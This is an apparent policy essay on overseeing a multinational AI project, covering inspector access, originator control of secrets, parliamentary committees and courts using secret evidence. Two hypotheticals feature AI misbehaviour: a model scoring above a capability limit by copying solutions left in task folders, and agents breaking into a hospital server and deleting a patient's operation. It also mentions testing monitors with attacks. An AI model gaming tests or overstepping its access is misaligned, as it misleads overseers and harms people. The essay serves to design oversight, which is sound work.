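Amodei has proposed that a company may remove security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or third-party material from a report, but may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. "Commercially sensitive" could cover nearly everything about how a model was trained. The OPCW's arrangement is safer. The inspected state names the unrelated secrets it wants withheld, and the organisation grants these requests where possible but makes the decision itself.

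Readers also need to know where material has been removed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. This is useful, but Charnock and colleagues point out that the report doesn't mark every place where supporting context is missing. Readers therefore have to trust METR's statement, which a parliament shouldn't have to do for a project it is paying for.

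#### Who may read the notes

A joint project couldn't give its inspectors' notebooks the same protection as chemical inspectors' papers, because one page can describe a training method. But if the project's security staff read the notes, they will learn what the inspectors suspect and who has been talking to them.

Other fields have found ways to let people read secrets without taking them away. Companies planning a merger are still competitors until the deal closes, so they share sensitive figures only in clean rooms. Gomez and colleagues propose similar rooms for evaluators of AI models. In American patent cases, experts for one side can read the other side's source code on a secured computer at the offices of the other side's lawyers. Research centres that hold medical records let scientists analyse them on site and check the results for personal details before releasing them.

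The project should combine these approaches. The inspectorate would have its own locked room at each site, and inspectors' notes would stay there. Before each report left the site, an inspectorate officer from a different founding country than the inspector would check it for technical secrets only. The project could ask for further cuts, but it would never see the notes.

### Sixty-five examiners at JPMorgan

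Inspectors can have very good access and still achieve nothing, an objection that Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes in its title. For example, in 2012 the American bank JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on trades by its London office. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises large American banks, had about 65 examiners working inside JPMorgan at the time. A Senate investigation found that the agency had received reports of the London office repeatedly breaking its risk limits and hadn't followed them up.

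The examiners had enough access, but they needed to make the bank explain any broken limit by a certain date. Inspectors of a joint project should likewise write down, before each examination, which of the project's claims they are testing and what result would count against each one. A parliament can compare a finding such as "We tried 200 attacks, and the monitors caught 150" with what the project has claimed, whereas it learns very little from "We looked at the monitoring for three weeks."

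They should also estimate what they missed. Suppose two inspectors test the same monitor separately. One finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and 4 of these are the same. The second inspector has found a third of the first one's faults, so she has probably found about a third of all the faults there are. The estimated total is

12 × 10 ÷ 4 = 30.

Together they have found 18 different faults, so about 12 remain to be found. The true number is probably higher, because both inspectors tend to find the easy ones. The calculation adds almost no work if two people are already doing the inspection, but they must not compare notes until the end.

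### Who pays the inspector

Today's AI evaluators depend on the companies they examine, because they need permission to enter and may need to be invited back. At OpenAI, METR relied on free computing and needed consent for its extra visits. An evaluator that offends its host can lose its access, and its staff will know that, though none of this shows that the findings were too lenient.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that such dependence matters a great deal. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For a random group of plants, Esther Duflo and three other economists instead assigned the auditors by lot, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the legal limit, and the plants then polluted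 less.

The economists made all these changes together, so nobody can say how much of the effect came from the money and how much from the repeated measurements. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging a model. But a joint project could adopt all the changes. The nine parliaments could pay the inspectorate a fixed percentage of the project's spending, so that its budget would grow with the project and the project's managers would never handle the money. A second team could repeat some of the inspectorate's work.

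For company evaluators, Charnock and colleagues ask for less. They want these evaluators to control their own reports, disclose conflicts of interest, and avoid both significant commercial ties to the developer and payments that depend on the findings. These requirements are sensible, but they don't help an evaluator whom the company stops inviting.

### Do residents go native?

A resident inspector tends to become friendly with her hosts over the years, and may start to see problems as they do. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, why its supervisors had not seen the financial crisis coming. He reported that they deferred too much to the banks. One person told him that they had seen this deference set in within three weeks of starting the job.

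Nuclear power is a more mixed case. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at each plant. It had residents at Davis-Besse during the years when acid was eating through the reactor lid, and they didn't recognise the signs. But officials at headquarters made the commission's worst decision there, so keeping inspectors away from the plant wouldn't have prevented it. They let the plant postpone a shutdown for inspection, and the commission's inspector general later concluded that they did so in large part to spare the owner money.

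There is also some evidence that close supervision works. Economists at the New York Fed compared similar banks that received different amounts of supervisors' time. The banks that received more held less risky loans and came through downturns better, and they grew and earned as much as the others. The Fed isn't a neutral judge of bank supervision, and the study measured how much time supervisors spent on a bank rather than whether they were based there, but it gives no reason to remove resident inspectors.

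The usual precautions are to rotate inspectors and make them wait before they can work for the host. In the United States, for example, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. The existence of such rules doesn't prove that they work. Rotation also means that every new inspector has to learn the systems again. Charnock et al. suggest that off-site colleagues periodically review the findings, which would keep the residents' knowledge and add a reviewer who has never met the hosts. A joint project should use both rotation and off-site review, replacing perhaps a third of each team every year.

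### When the host is a government

A company that turns evaluators away damages its reputation. A government can refuse inspectors a visa, deny them a clearance or close the gate, and no police force will make it let them in.

States have used these powers to keep out particular inspectors. In 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several IAEA inspectors, about a third of the most experienced group working there, as its agreement with the agency allowed. From 2021 Syria refused a visa to one member of an OPCW team that was checking its declarations, which stalled its talks with the OPCW for a long time.

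The chemical treaty limits when a state can make such refusals. A state may reject an inspector when the OPCW proposes her name, and may object later with 30 days' notice. Once it has been told of an inspection, it can no longer remove anyone from that team. If refusals leave too few inspectors, the OPCW's director-general takes the matter to its Executive Council.

Clearances would be a worse obstacle for a joint project, because nine governments might each want to vet every inspector. If each rejected 10% of candidates, independently of the others, only 0.9⁹ ≈ 39% would pass. If each rejected 20%, only 13% would. The founders should therefore agree on one vetting process whose result they all accept. Each government could still refuse a few inspectors a year, but would have to give the other founders its reasons.

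Copying the chemical treaty's rule on nationality would also cause problems. It would bar Americans from inspecting American sites, which would hold half of the computing. Only the United States and the United Kingdom could lawfully see tests about nuclear weapons, so the British would have to examine those tests alone. The rule also excludes nationals of the country that requests an inspection, so if Britain had requested it, nobody could examine them. The project should let host nationals join a team, but not lead it or form a majority.

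The founders also need a rule for who can block an inspection. Under the chemical treaty, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes against it within 12 hours. If the nine founders adopted this rule with one vote each, it would take seven of them to block an inspection. If votes were weighted by equity instead, the United States would need allies holding at least another 23% of the votes. Either version would be much better than requiring a majority in favour, which would let the United States block any inspection alone.

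None of these measures can get inspectors into a site that refuses them entry, so refusal should have consequences that don't depend on a new vote. On the first day, the inspectorate would tell all nine parliaments that it can no longer vouch for the site. After a week, the founders would stop unlocking new weights for use there. Under Forethought's plan, unlocking takes six of the nine founders, so any four could block it by keeping to the rule. To stop a model the site was already running, they would need the kill switches, which no government is likely to use over a refused visa.

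## Can parliamentarians from several countries be given secret information?

The Dutch parliament might have no right to read an inspectors' report on a joint project. Governments give secrets to parliamentarians, but the state that supplied a secret usually decides who sees it. In a project with nine founders, any one of them could therefore withhold what it had supplied from the other eight parliaments. The founders can prevent this only by agreeing in the treaty which parliamentarians may see secrets without the supplying state's permission.

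### How one state can shut out eight parliaments

Each state decides for itself who may see its secrets by granting clearances. A clearance is a formal decision, usually made after vetting, that a person may receive secrets up to a given level. A Dutch clearance gives access to American files only if the United States has agreed to recognise it.

Even then, parliamentarians can be refused information under originator control, which intelligence services also call the third-party rule: whoever supplied a secret decides who else may receive it. Suppose American intelligence warns the project's board that a rival is about to release a dangerous model, and the board votes to speed up a training run in response, with the Dutch delegate in favour. When a committee in The Hague asks why, the minister replies that the reason came from the United States, which hasn't agreed to share it with parliament.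 The minister would have to give the same answer even if every member of the committee had the highest Dutch clearance.

The rule exists because a service that passes on other people's secrets soon stops receiving them, and a joint project would want its members to share what they know about thefts and rival programmes.

Originator control should apply only to information a state brings into the project. If an American company trains the model in Texas with the project's money, American officials might argue that the test results are American information. The treaty should therefore make the project the originator of everything its staff and contractors produce.

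### Vetting, office or a small group

Governments have three main ways to decide which legislators may see secrets:

| | Who chooses the readers | Why a foreign government might accept them | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Parliament or the government, subject to a security check | It already trusts officials who pass such checks | A government can keep out a critic |
| Access by office | Voters and parliament | Secrecy rules, sometimes with criminal penalties | Nobody can refuse a member with dubious contacts |
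| Small leadership group | The parties, when they pick their leaders | Very few people know | Leaders are busy and often can't bring staff |

Canada vets the members of its National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians, who need a top secret clearance and can't rely on parliamentary privilege if they disclose what they learn. Members of the US Congress get access by virtue of their office and need no clearance, though their staff do. The US approach prevents a hostile security service from denying access to opposition members, but in a joint project each country would have to trust whomever the other countries' voters elected.

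Parliamentarians from several countries can be given secret information. Under a 2014 agreement with the Council, where EU governments meet, members of the European Parliament can read some classified documents on matters outside foreign and security policy. To read anything marked secret or above, a member needs a clearance from her home country. If the document came from a member state or an outside country, that state has to consent. The agreement therefore lets the Parliament receive secrets without weakening the originator's control over who sees them.

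The size of the oversight body also matters. The EU's police agency, Europol, answers to a Joint Parliamentary Scrutiny Group with up to four members from each national parliament and up to sixteen from the European Parliament. The group has more than a hundred members, who meet mostly in public and work from papers that Europol can safely show to all of them. A joint project could use a similar assembly to discuss its published findings, but it would need a much smaller body to discuss the secret ones.

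The smallest body of this kind is the American "Gang of Eight". According to the Los Angeles Times article *Lawmakers briefed on Nvidia affair as security concerns mount*, its members are the congressional leaders and the heads of the two intelligence committees, from both parties. In extraordinary circumstances, the law lets a president tell only these eight about a covert operation. A group this small can be told something quickly, but it still needs a larger one to investigate. In November 2026, intelligence officials briefed the eight on a reported affair between Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and a suspected Chinese spy. Hakeem Jeffries, one of the eight, promptly said that a full briefing would be necessary.

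### The German selector lists

The fullest account of originator control keeping information from a parliament comes from Germany. Its foreign intelligence service, the BND, searched data from an internet hub on behalf of the US National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA supplied the search terms, or selectors, such as phone numbers and email addresses. In 2013 the press reported that the targets included German and other European officials and companies. The German parliament, the Bundestag, set up a committee of inquiry in March 2014, which asked the government for evidence of what the BND had known, including the lists of selectors.

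The government handed over other evidence, but it needed American consent to share the lists. The United States regarded the committee as a third party and didn't consent. In June 2015 the government formally refused to hand them over.

Instead, it proposed that an expert trusted by both sides read the lists and report on them. The committee agreed and gave the expert a questionnaire. The "person of trust" was the administrative judge Kurt Graulich, as DW's *Opposition in NSA spy scandal files constitutional complaint* reported. He concentrated on nearly 40,000 selectors that the BND had rejected. The public version of his report gave statistics and described the targets by type, such as German embassies, EU institutions, and members of European governments and their staff, but didn't name them.

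The two opposition parties, the Greens and the Left, wanted the lists themselves and went to court in September 2015. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of 13 October 2016* (2016) went against them. The judges reasoned as follows:

1. In principle the committee had a right to the lists, because the right to see files is at the core of a parliamentary inquiry.
2. Germany's promise of secrecy to the United States couldn't override that right by itself, because the constitution ranks above international agreements.
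3. Graulich's report didn't satisfy the right either, because he wasn't acting as an arm of the committee.
4. However, breaking the promise could damage Germany's security, since its services depend on American cooperation. The government has wide discretion in judging such damage, and its assessment was reasonable.
5. This danger outweighed the committee's right. Parliament already knew a good deal about the cooperation, partly from Graulich, and the names of the targets were "more a matter of general and political interest" than essential to its oversight.

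Points 3 and 5 are in tension, because a report that couldn't replace the lists helped to justify withholding them. The last point is also debatable. A committee that wants to know whether the BND checked the selectors properly can learn a lot from statistics. But if it has to decide whether Germany should continue the cooperation, it matters a great deal whether the targets included, say, French ministers or a European aircraft maker with American competitors.

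For a joint project, the most important part of the order is about who counts as a "third party". The judges said the German government can't treat the Bundestag as an outsider to German secrets, because parliament shares responsibility for the state's welfare and its secrecy rules are backed by criminal penalties. But the United States decides who is a third party to American secrets, and the German government only had to make reasonable efforts to get American consent and explain to the committee why it was refusing.

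The order also shows how easily a committee's minority can be barred from suing. The judges dismissed a separate application from the committee's opposition members because only a minority representing at least a quarter of the Bundestag could bring one. The two parties had to sue as parliamentary groups on behalf of the whole Bundestag, although its majority hadn't asked them to. Another oversight panel, the G 10 committee, separately tried to get the lists and lost on technical grounds, according to Fox News' *Top German court rejects lawmakers request for NSA targets*.

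A trusted reader like Graulich is still better than nothing, and a joint project will sometimes need one. For example, only Americans and Britons could read the tests on nuclear weapons. The parliamentarians should choose the reader themselves, from a list of people who may lawfully see the material. They should also be able to send the reader back with more questions.

### The 2020 ruling

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered the third-party rule again in a case about the BND's surveillance of foreigners abroad. *Judgment of the First Senate of 19 May 2020* (2020) found the law behind that surveillance unconstitutional, partly because nobody independent was checking the surveillance properly. The existing overseers had found that the rule restricted them in practice, according to an extract of the judgment published by GUARDINT, a research project on surveillance oversight.

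The judges required two kinds of oversight. A body resembling a court would make binding decisions on the most important steps. An administrative body would run random checks on any part of the surveillance, on its own initiative. Both would have their own budgets and full-time experts. The BND would have to give them its documents, information about its software and access to its premises.

The judgment also says that the third-party rule must not obstruct this oversight. The government has to design the new bodies, and change its agreements with foreign services, so that the bodies no longer count as third parties. The judges thought this was realistic because the rule is only a practice among intelligence services and can change. They pointed out that British overseers already had full access.

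The later judgment mentions the refusal of the lists without criticising it, so it should not be read as reversing the 2016 order. The third-party rule does not apply to the new bodies, because they stay outside parliament and "its political communication channels". Germany may still limit what these bodies pass on to parliamentarians, but they must regularly inform the parliamentary oversight panel. As a last resort, they must also be able to bring their objections to parliament in an abstract form that reveals no secrets. Germany's Independent Control Council began this work in 2022.

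A joint project could easily follow this model for inspectors and judges by making them insiders from the start. It would help parliamentarians less. The German bodies check only whether the BND obeys the law. The judgment describes parliamentary oversight as broader, because parliament also has to ask whether the government acted sensibly. An inspector might confirm that the project was entitled to speed up its training run. Parliamentarians can't judge whether doing so was foolish, which is a political question, unless they know about the warning from American intelligence.

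### Everything goes to Washington and Beijing

A treaty, unlike a national court, can make the suppliers give up their veto in advance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a draft treaty that does this for two states. The treaty would stop work towards superintelligence, defined as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, so there would be no joint project to oversee. Inspectors would still have to check chips, training runs and research.

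The United States and China would initially be the only members of the treaty's executive council. The draft requires a technical body to give them, unfiltered, everything it receives or produces, including declarations, monitoring data and inspection results. All other states would depend on the council for access. It could invite some of them to its discussions and give them the sensitive information they needed to take part.

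This makes sense between two rivals, since neither has to wonder what the technical body is hiding from it. But it would discourage people from giving the technical body information. Suppose Japan discovers a secret data centre in China and reports it. The technical body would have to pass the report to China, which might work out how Japan knew. Japan would probably prefer to tell only the United States.

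Whistleblowers would have a similar problem. The draft allows their identities to be revealed only when strictly necessary, but it isn't clear how this fits with a duty to give China everything. A Chinese engineer would want that settled before she reported anything.

The draft would also do little for parliamentarians. The information would go to the two governments, to support checks that build on their intelligence agencies. In a note on protecting secrets, Scher and colleagues mention originator control as a practice to adapt, though they acknowledge that it may keep information from oversight bodies.

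A joint project could use the automatic delivery with different recipients. Inspectors would receive everything relevant to their work except the identities of secret sources. Their findings would go to a small parliamentary committee on a fixed date. Before that date, a state that had supplied some of the information would have perhaps five working days to request changes that protect its source. It could have a passage reworded but not removed, and the inspectors would settle any dispute.

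In the example of the training run, American intelligence might object to a sentence describing an intercepted phone call. The committee could then read that "the board acted on a warning that a rival was close to releasing a dangerous model, and two delegates doubted the warning". That is enough for the committee to question the Dutch minister about his vote.

### Do parliamentarians leak?

Parliamentarians sometimes leak, but there is little evidence that they leak more than officials do. The usual American evidence is a count by Senate intelligence committee staff, who found about 150 disclosures of classified information in major newspapers from the first half of 1986. The newspapers attributed only a small share to Congress, and most of the rest seemed to come from the executive branch.

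That count is weaker evidence than it sounds. Reporters protect their sources, so the attributions may be vague or misleading. The executive branch also has far more people who know secrets. If Congress was behind 10% of the leaks but had 1% of the people with access, those in Congress would have leaked, on average, about eleven times as often as executive officials. Nobody seems to have a reliable figure for leaks per person.

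The German inquiry had leaks on both sides. A BND employee sold more than 200 documents to the CIA and went to prison for it. Then in December 2016, a few weeks after the court published its order on the selector lists, WikiLeaks released over 2,000 documents from the inquiry. Police reportedly suspected somebody in parliament. Small groups aren't immune either. In 2014 a Dutch newspaper reported what ministers had told parliament's intelligence committee, which consisted of party leaders, and an investigation never found out who was responsible. (The American committee on atomic energy, by contrast, had no known leak in its first years.)

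A rough calculation helps to put the risk in proportion. Suppose the project has 2,000 staff and each has a 0.5% chance per year of leaking something. The expected number of leaks is

2,000 × 0.005 = 10 per year.

A committee of 18 parliamentarians who leaked as readily as the staff would add 0.09. If they leaked ten times as readily, they would add 0.9, or about 8% of the new total. They would also have much less to leak, since they would never receive the weights or working attack code.

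Parliamentarians have a stronger political motive to leak secrets, and often some legal protection if they do. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a meeting of his subcommittee, and the US constitution shielded him from prosecution. A joint project therefore can't rely on criminal penalties alone. The founders could agree that a member who leaks loses her place on the committee and that her parliament sends a replacement. Cutting off the whole parliament would punish members who kept the secret, and it would give a government that dislikes oversight a reason to hope for a leak.

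### Knowing and not being able to say

If governments protect secrets too tightly, a legislator may know that something is wrong but be unable to act. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, attended a secret briefing on a programme to monitor communications without court warrants. He then sent a handwritten letter to Vice President Dick Cheney and kept a sealed copy. He wrote that he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities" because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and wasn't allowed to consult staff or counsel.

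The programme continued. After the New York Times revealed it in December 2005, President Bush defended it partly by saying that his administration had briefed congressional leaders more than a dozen times. Rockefeller released his letter to show that he had been concerned. The committee's Republican chairman replied that he remembered Rockefeller supporting the programme at briefings. Whoever was right, the restrictions meant that nobody had to answer Rockefeller's letter, while the administration could still claim that Congress knew about the programme.

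Cleared staff alone don't solve the problem. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden, who had cleared staff, asked the director of national intelligence at a public hearing whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. The director said no. Wyden knew from classified briefings that the answer was wrong, but he couldn't say so in public. The public found out three months later from Edward Snowden's leaks.

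The December 2026 hearings on Nvidia show a different version of this difficulty. Three committees of the House of Representatives were to question Huang about his relationship with the suspected spy and about how Nvidia's best chips had reached China. The day before, the intelligence committee's chairman, Rick Crawford, withdrew his committee. The journalists Drozdiak and Birnbaum report that he worried members would hint at classified knowledge in an unclassified setting. The committee's senior Democrat, Jim Himes, objected that its members were especially well placed to ask about the chips because the spy agencies brief them regularly. One of Crawford's fellow Republicans called the committee's absence "disgraceful", though she expected a classified hearing to follow.

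Huang answered questions under oath for nearly 12 hours. One of the committee chairmen who questioned him said they most often heard "I do not recall" and "I don't know", according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). Members who had read the intelligence might have known which of those answers to press him on. CBS News' *Nvidia's Huang meets with top Democrat on House Intelligence Committee* reported that Himes met Huang alone for 45 minutes the next morning, and that Crawford's spokesperson called the meeting inappropriate.

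Crawford's worry was reasonable, because a question can reveal what the asker knows. If a parliamentarian asks a joint project's director in public why he stopped a training run on 4 March, everyone learns that he stopped it. But this is a reason to hold a classified session soon after the unclassified one, with the intelligence committee present. International Business Times' *House Intelligence Committee Is Dropped From Jensen Huang Hearing* (2026) reports that Crawford's side promised a separate classified session, but a Democratic spokesperson said Crawford hadn't formally requested one.

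### A committee of eighteen

The parliamentary committee for a joint project could have two members from each of the nine parliaments, one from the governing parties and one from the opposition. Each parliament would choose its own members. Like the inspectors, the members would go through a single vetting process for all nine governments, which would check for things like debts and contacts with foreign intelligence services. A member who failed could ask the inspectorate to review the decision, so that no government could quietly remove a critic.

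The treaty would state that the committee isn't a third party. Without that sentence, the founders would have to rely on each supplier's goodwill every time, as the Bundestag did.

The members would share a small security-cleared staff with at least one lawyer and one engineer, and every member could consult them about anything she had read. Rockefeller might still have been unsure about the surveillance programme after talking to a lawyer, but he would have known what to ask.

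Any two members should also be able to tell all nine parliaments publicly that they object to a particular decision, without giving the secret reasons. The project's board should then have to reply to the committee within a week. A rival would learn very little from hearing that seven of the eighteen members object to deploying a model, but a Dutch parliamentarian outside the committee would know to ask some questions before she votes.

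## How can a court use evidence that must stay secret?

The parliamentary committee can object to a decision, but it can't give a dismissed engineer her job back or award compensation to somebody the project has harmed. Only a court can do either, and it has to treat both sides fairly even if one of them isn't allowed to see the evidence.

The judges should be able to read every document that matters to the case. The other side should get a summary specific enough to answer, and a security-cleared lawyer with an engineer's help should challenge whatever stays secret. If the project withholds a document the judges ask for, the judges should be free to assume it would have hurt the project's case.

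### An engineer, a patient and a government

Suppose three cases reach the court:

- An engineer claims that the project dismissed her for reporting a safety problem.
- A patient sues because the project's agents broke into a Spanish hospital's server and deleted her operation from the calendar.
- Japan claims that the project broke the treaty by ordering it to switch off a model it had trained.

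| | Engineer | Patient | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No | A sealed copy that an expert can run, if the cause is in dispute | No, since Japan has its own model |
| Capability results | Those her managers had read | What the project knew about the agents beforehand | The disputed test |
| Incident record | If her warning concerned an incident | The logs and the cause analysis | Rarely |
| Compute log | Rarely | Entries showing which model was running | Entries for the training run, if its size is in dispute |
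| Deliberation record | Who decided to dismiss her, and why | Why the project kept the agents running | The vote, and the reasons for it |

The patient's case needs the most secret material, but the treaty could reduce that need. Under the international conventions on nuclear liability, the operator of a plant pays for the damage from an accident whether or not it was careless. If the joint project accepted the same rule, the patient would have to show only that the project's agents deleted her appointment. The court could then decide the case without seeing the capability results or the deliberation record.

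In all three cases, the court should first order the project to preserve the evidence. The European Court of Human Rights' *Rules of Court* (2025) provide for duty judges who can issue urgent orders when someone's rights are at risk of irreparable harm. A court for the joint project would also need duty judges.

### Which court?

International organisations often have immunity from national courts, so the three claimants might have no court that could hear their claims. In 2010 UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, where it killed about 10,000 people. Victims sued the UN in New York, and American judges dismissed the case because of the UN's immunity.

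An engineer who works for an American contractor, rather than for the project itself, could sue her employer. But the US government can ask a judge to exclude evidence as a state secret, which sometimes ends the case.

No existing European court has jurisdiction over all nine founders in Forethought's plan. Only Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom are subject to the European Court of Human Rights, and only Germany and the Netherlands belong to the EU. The treaty therefore has to create a court and state who may sue, including contractors' staff and people outside the member states. It should also treat the judges as part of the project, so that originator control can't be used to keep documents from them.

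The founders have a selfish reason to do this. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights accepted the European Space Agency's immunity from a claim by two workers in Germany, partly because the agency had its own appeals board. National judges might be less willing to respect the immunity of a project without such a body.

### Four ways to handle a secret document

| Method | What the other side sees | What it can contest | What it can't contest |
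|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | The document, with some passages removed | The wording, date and meaning of what remains | Whether a removed passage changes the meaning |
| Summary | The main allegations and facts | The allegations, with its own evidence | The reliability of the source, or details that the summary leaves out |
| Special advocate | Usually a summary | The secret evidence too, but only through a cleared lawyer who has read it | Details that only the party itself could recognise as wrong |
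| Judges alone | At most, that the evidence exists | The need for secrecy, in general terms | The evidence |

Judges can combine these methods. They might release most of an incident report, summarise two paragraphs and let a special advocate read the full text.

### Yassin Kadi's frozen assets

In October 2001, at the request of the United States, a UN committee put the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi on a list of people it linked to al-Qaeda. The EU froze his assets. After Kadi won a first judgment in 2008, the UN committee gave the European Commission a summary of its reasons but none of the evidence, and the Commission kept him on the EU's list.

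In its 2013 judgment *Kadi II*, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled for him again. It held that secrecy is "no valid objection" to showing evidence to the EU's judges, though it may justify keeping that evidence from the other side. The authority bears the burden of proving its reasons. It may choose which evidence to produce, but the judges disregard any reason that evidence doesn't support.

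The summary contained five reasons. One was that Kadi had owned Albanian firms that passed money to extremists, which the judges found too vague because it didn't name the firms, the extremists or the dates. The other four were specific enough for him to answer in detail. One of these was that terrorists might have planned an attack at a Bosnian bank in which he held shares, and he replied with auditors' reports on the bank. One proven reason could have been enough to keep him on the list, but the Commission had no evidence to rebut his replies, so he won. By then nearly twelve years had passed, and the UN had already taken him off its own list.

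The EU General Court (2024), which hears most such cases first, has a detailed procedure for security secrets in Article 105 of its rules:

1. A party that wants to rely on a secret document hands it to the judges, with a separate, non-secret explanation of why the other side shouldn't see it. If a member state supplied the document, the explanation can include that state's reasons.
2. The judges decide whether the document is relevant and really has to stay secret.
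3. If it doesn't have to, they ask the party to release it. If the party refuses, they ignore the document.
4. If it does, they decide how the other side can respond, for example through a summary of the essential content.
5. The party then has two weeks to withdraw the document, in which case the judges ignore it.
6. If the document stays in and is essential to the ruling, the judges may rely on it even though the other side hasn't seen it. They must take account of the fact that the other side couldn't answer.

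A joint project's court could copy most of this. The second step is especially valuable because someone other than the project decides whether the secret is real. The sixth is more worrying because it would let the project win with evidence that nobody on the other side has tested.

### The training camp and the alibi

The fairness objection is that nobody can answer evidence they haven't seen. The strict form of this objection rules out secret evidence altogether. Amnesty International's *Joint NGO Response* (2018) opposed any use of secret evidence to take away a person's human rights, with or without special advocates. The usual reply is that a good summary of the evidence gives people enough to defend themselves.

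The European Court of Human Rights tested that reply in *A. and Others v. United Kingdom* in 2009. After the attacks of September 2001, the British government detained foreigners it suspected of terrorism but couldn't deport. A special tribunal reviewed each case and could read all the evidence, but the detainees saw only the open part. A special advocate argued for each detainee in the closed sessions, but after reading the secret material, she couldn't speak to the detainee again without the tribunal's permission.

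The court held that a special advocate is useful only if the detainee knows enough to instruct her. If the open allegation is that he attended a terrorist training camp at a particular place between particular dates, he can offer an alibi without knowing who reported him. But if the open material contains only general claims, and the decision rests "solely or to a decisive degree" on secret evidence, the procedure is unfair.

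By this standard, five of the nine detainees whose complaints the court examined had received enough information. The open allegations against them included meetings with named suspects on specific dates. Of the four who hadn't received enough, two knew that the government accused them of raising money for terrorists and had seen evidence of the money, but the evidence connecting it to terrorism was secret. The other two knew little more than which groups they were accused of joining.

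So a summary can be enough, but nearly half the summaries in this case weren't. Law Gazette's *Closed material* reports that later in 2009 the House of Lords, then the highest British court, applied the European standard to orders restricting suspects' movements. The Lords rejected the view of some English judges that disclosure was unnecessary if nothing the suspect said could make a difference. A judge who has heard only one side is badly placed to know whether the suspect's answer would make a difference.

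The ban on contact is harder to defend. Nine of the thirteen special advocates then serving told a British parliamentary committee that it caused them serious difficulties. An earlier Canadian system let the lawyer stay in touch with the person throughout. A joint project's court could let the special advocate send her client written questions once a judge outside the case has checked the questions for secrets.

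Secret evidence may also help the weaker side. The dismissed engineer might want the judges to read a secret memo that proves her right. The court could therefore use evidence in an individual's favour even if she hasn't seen it, but never as the sole or decisive evidence against her.

### Twenty-eight tasks out of fifty

Whether a summary is enough also depends on what the evidence is. Suppose the project allowed Japan to train its model on condition that the model couldn't complete more than half of a set of AI research tasks. The project's testers give the model 50 tasks, and it completes 28. The project orders Japan to switch the model off but refuses to show Japan the tasks, because Japan could train the model to fail them and because some reveal the project's own research.

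A summary that reads "the model exceeded the limit" would be as useless as the vague claim about the Albanian firms. A better one would give the score, the kinds of task, the time allowed, the tools and the scoring method. With that, Japan could make several arguments:

- 28 out of 50 fits a true success rate anywhere from about 42% to 69%, so the model may be under the limit.
- The testers gave the model tools that ordinary users wouldn't have.
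- Japan's own engineers ran similar tasks under the same conditions, and the model completed only a third of them.

But Japan couldn't find a fault in a particular task. Suppose eight of the tasks mistakenly came with a folder containing the solution, and the model copied all eight solutions. Without those tasks, it completed 20 of 42, or 48%, which is under the limit. Japan doesn't know the folders exist, so it can't ask about them. The judges might read all 50 transcripts without noticing. A special advocate with an engineer to help her would have a reasonable chance of finding the problem.

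The summary therefore lets Japan dispute what the score means, but not whether the test was sound. When a capability result could decide the case, the court should require a special advocate with technical help and have its own expert repeat the test with new tasks. Even with 200 tasks, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points, so the test might not settle whether a model this close to the limit is over it. The judges could keep the model switched off for a few weeks while the expert worked. After that, if they followed *Kadi II*, the project would have to prove that the model was over the limit.

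Japan is also unusually well placed to answer a summary, because it has the model. The patient has no model and knows nothing about the tests, so she would depend almost entirely on the special advocate. The engineer may have run the disputed test herself, but she can't discuss it with her own lawyer unless he has a clearance. The court should keep a list of cleared lawyers from all nine founders and let each claimant choose one.

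### Who helps the judges?

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court used to hear almost only from the government, which must report its own breaches to the court. In 2009 the National Security Agency admitted to the court that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the agency's phone records system. *Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts* (2022) quotes President Obama's later concern that a judge who "only hears one side of the story" might lean too far towards security.

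Congress responded in 2015 by providing for outside advisers to the court, each called an amicus curiae. Under the U.S. Code, the court must appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless it finds the appointment inappropriate. It may also appoint one in any other case, "including to provide technical expertise". The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Individuals Designated as Eligible to Serve as an Amicus Curiae* includes technology chiefs from security companies and a specialist in digital forensics.

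These advisers must be eligible for access to classified information. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review's *FISCR Order Appointing Amicus Curiae and Briefing Order* (2016) treated one adviser as court personnel for security purposes. This is a simple way to bring an expert into a secret case, and a joint project's court could appoint AI engineers on the same terms.

However, an amicus advises the judges and doesn't represent the person under surveillance. The court also decides which documents the amicus sees. In a dispute over a capability test, the judges' engineer might explain how the scoring works without looking for mistakes that would help Japan, so the special advocate needs her own engineer.

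### When the evidence belongs to somebody else

Suppose American intelligence warns the project that the engineer has met a foreign spy, and the project dismisses her. The United States doesn't want anyone else to see the warning.

Rule 70 of the UN tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia let a state give the prosecutor information in confidence, to help find other evidence. The prosecutor couldn't disclose the information or use it in court unless the state agreed. *Restriction of scope of testimony under Rule 70*, a digest of rulings published by the tribunal's successor, the IRMCT, explains that the promise of secrecy was meant to encourage states to cooperate.

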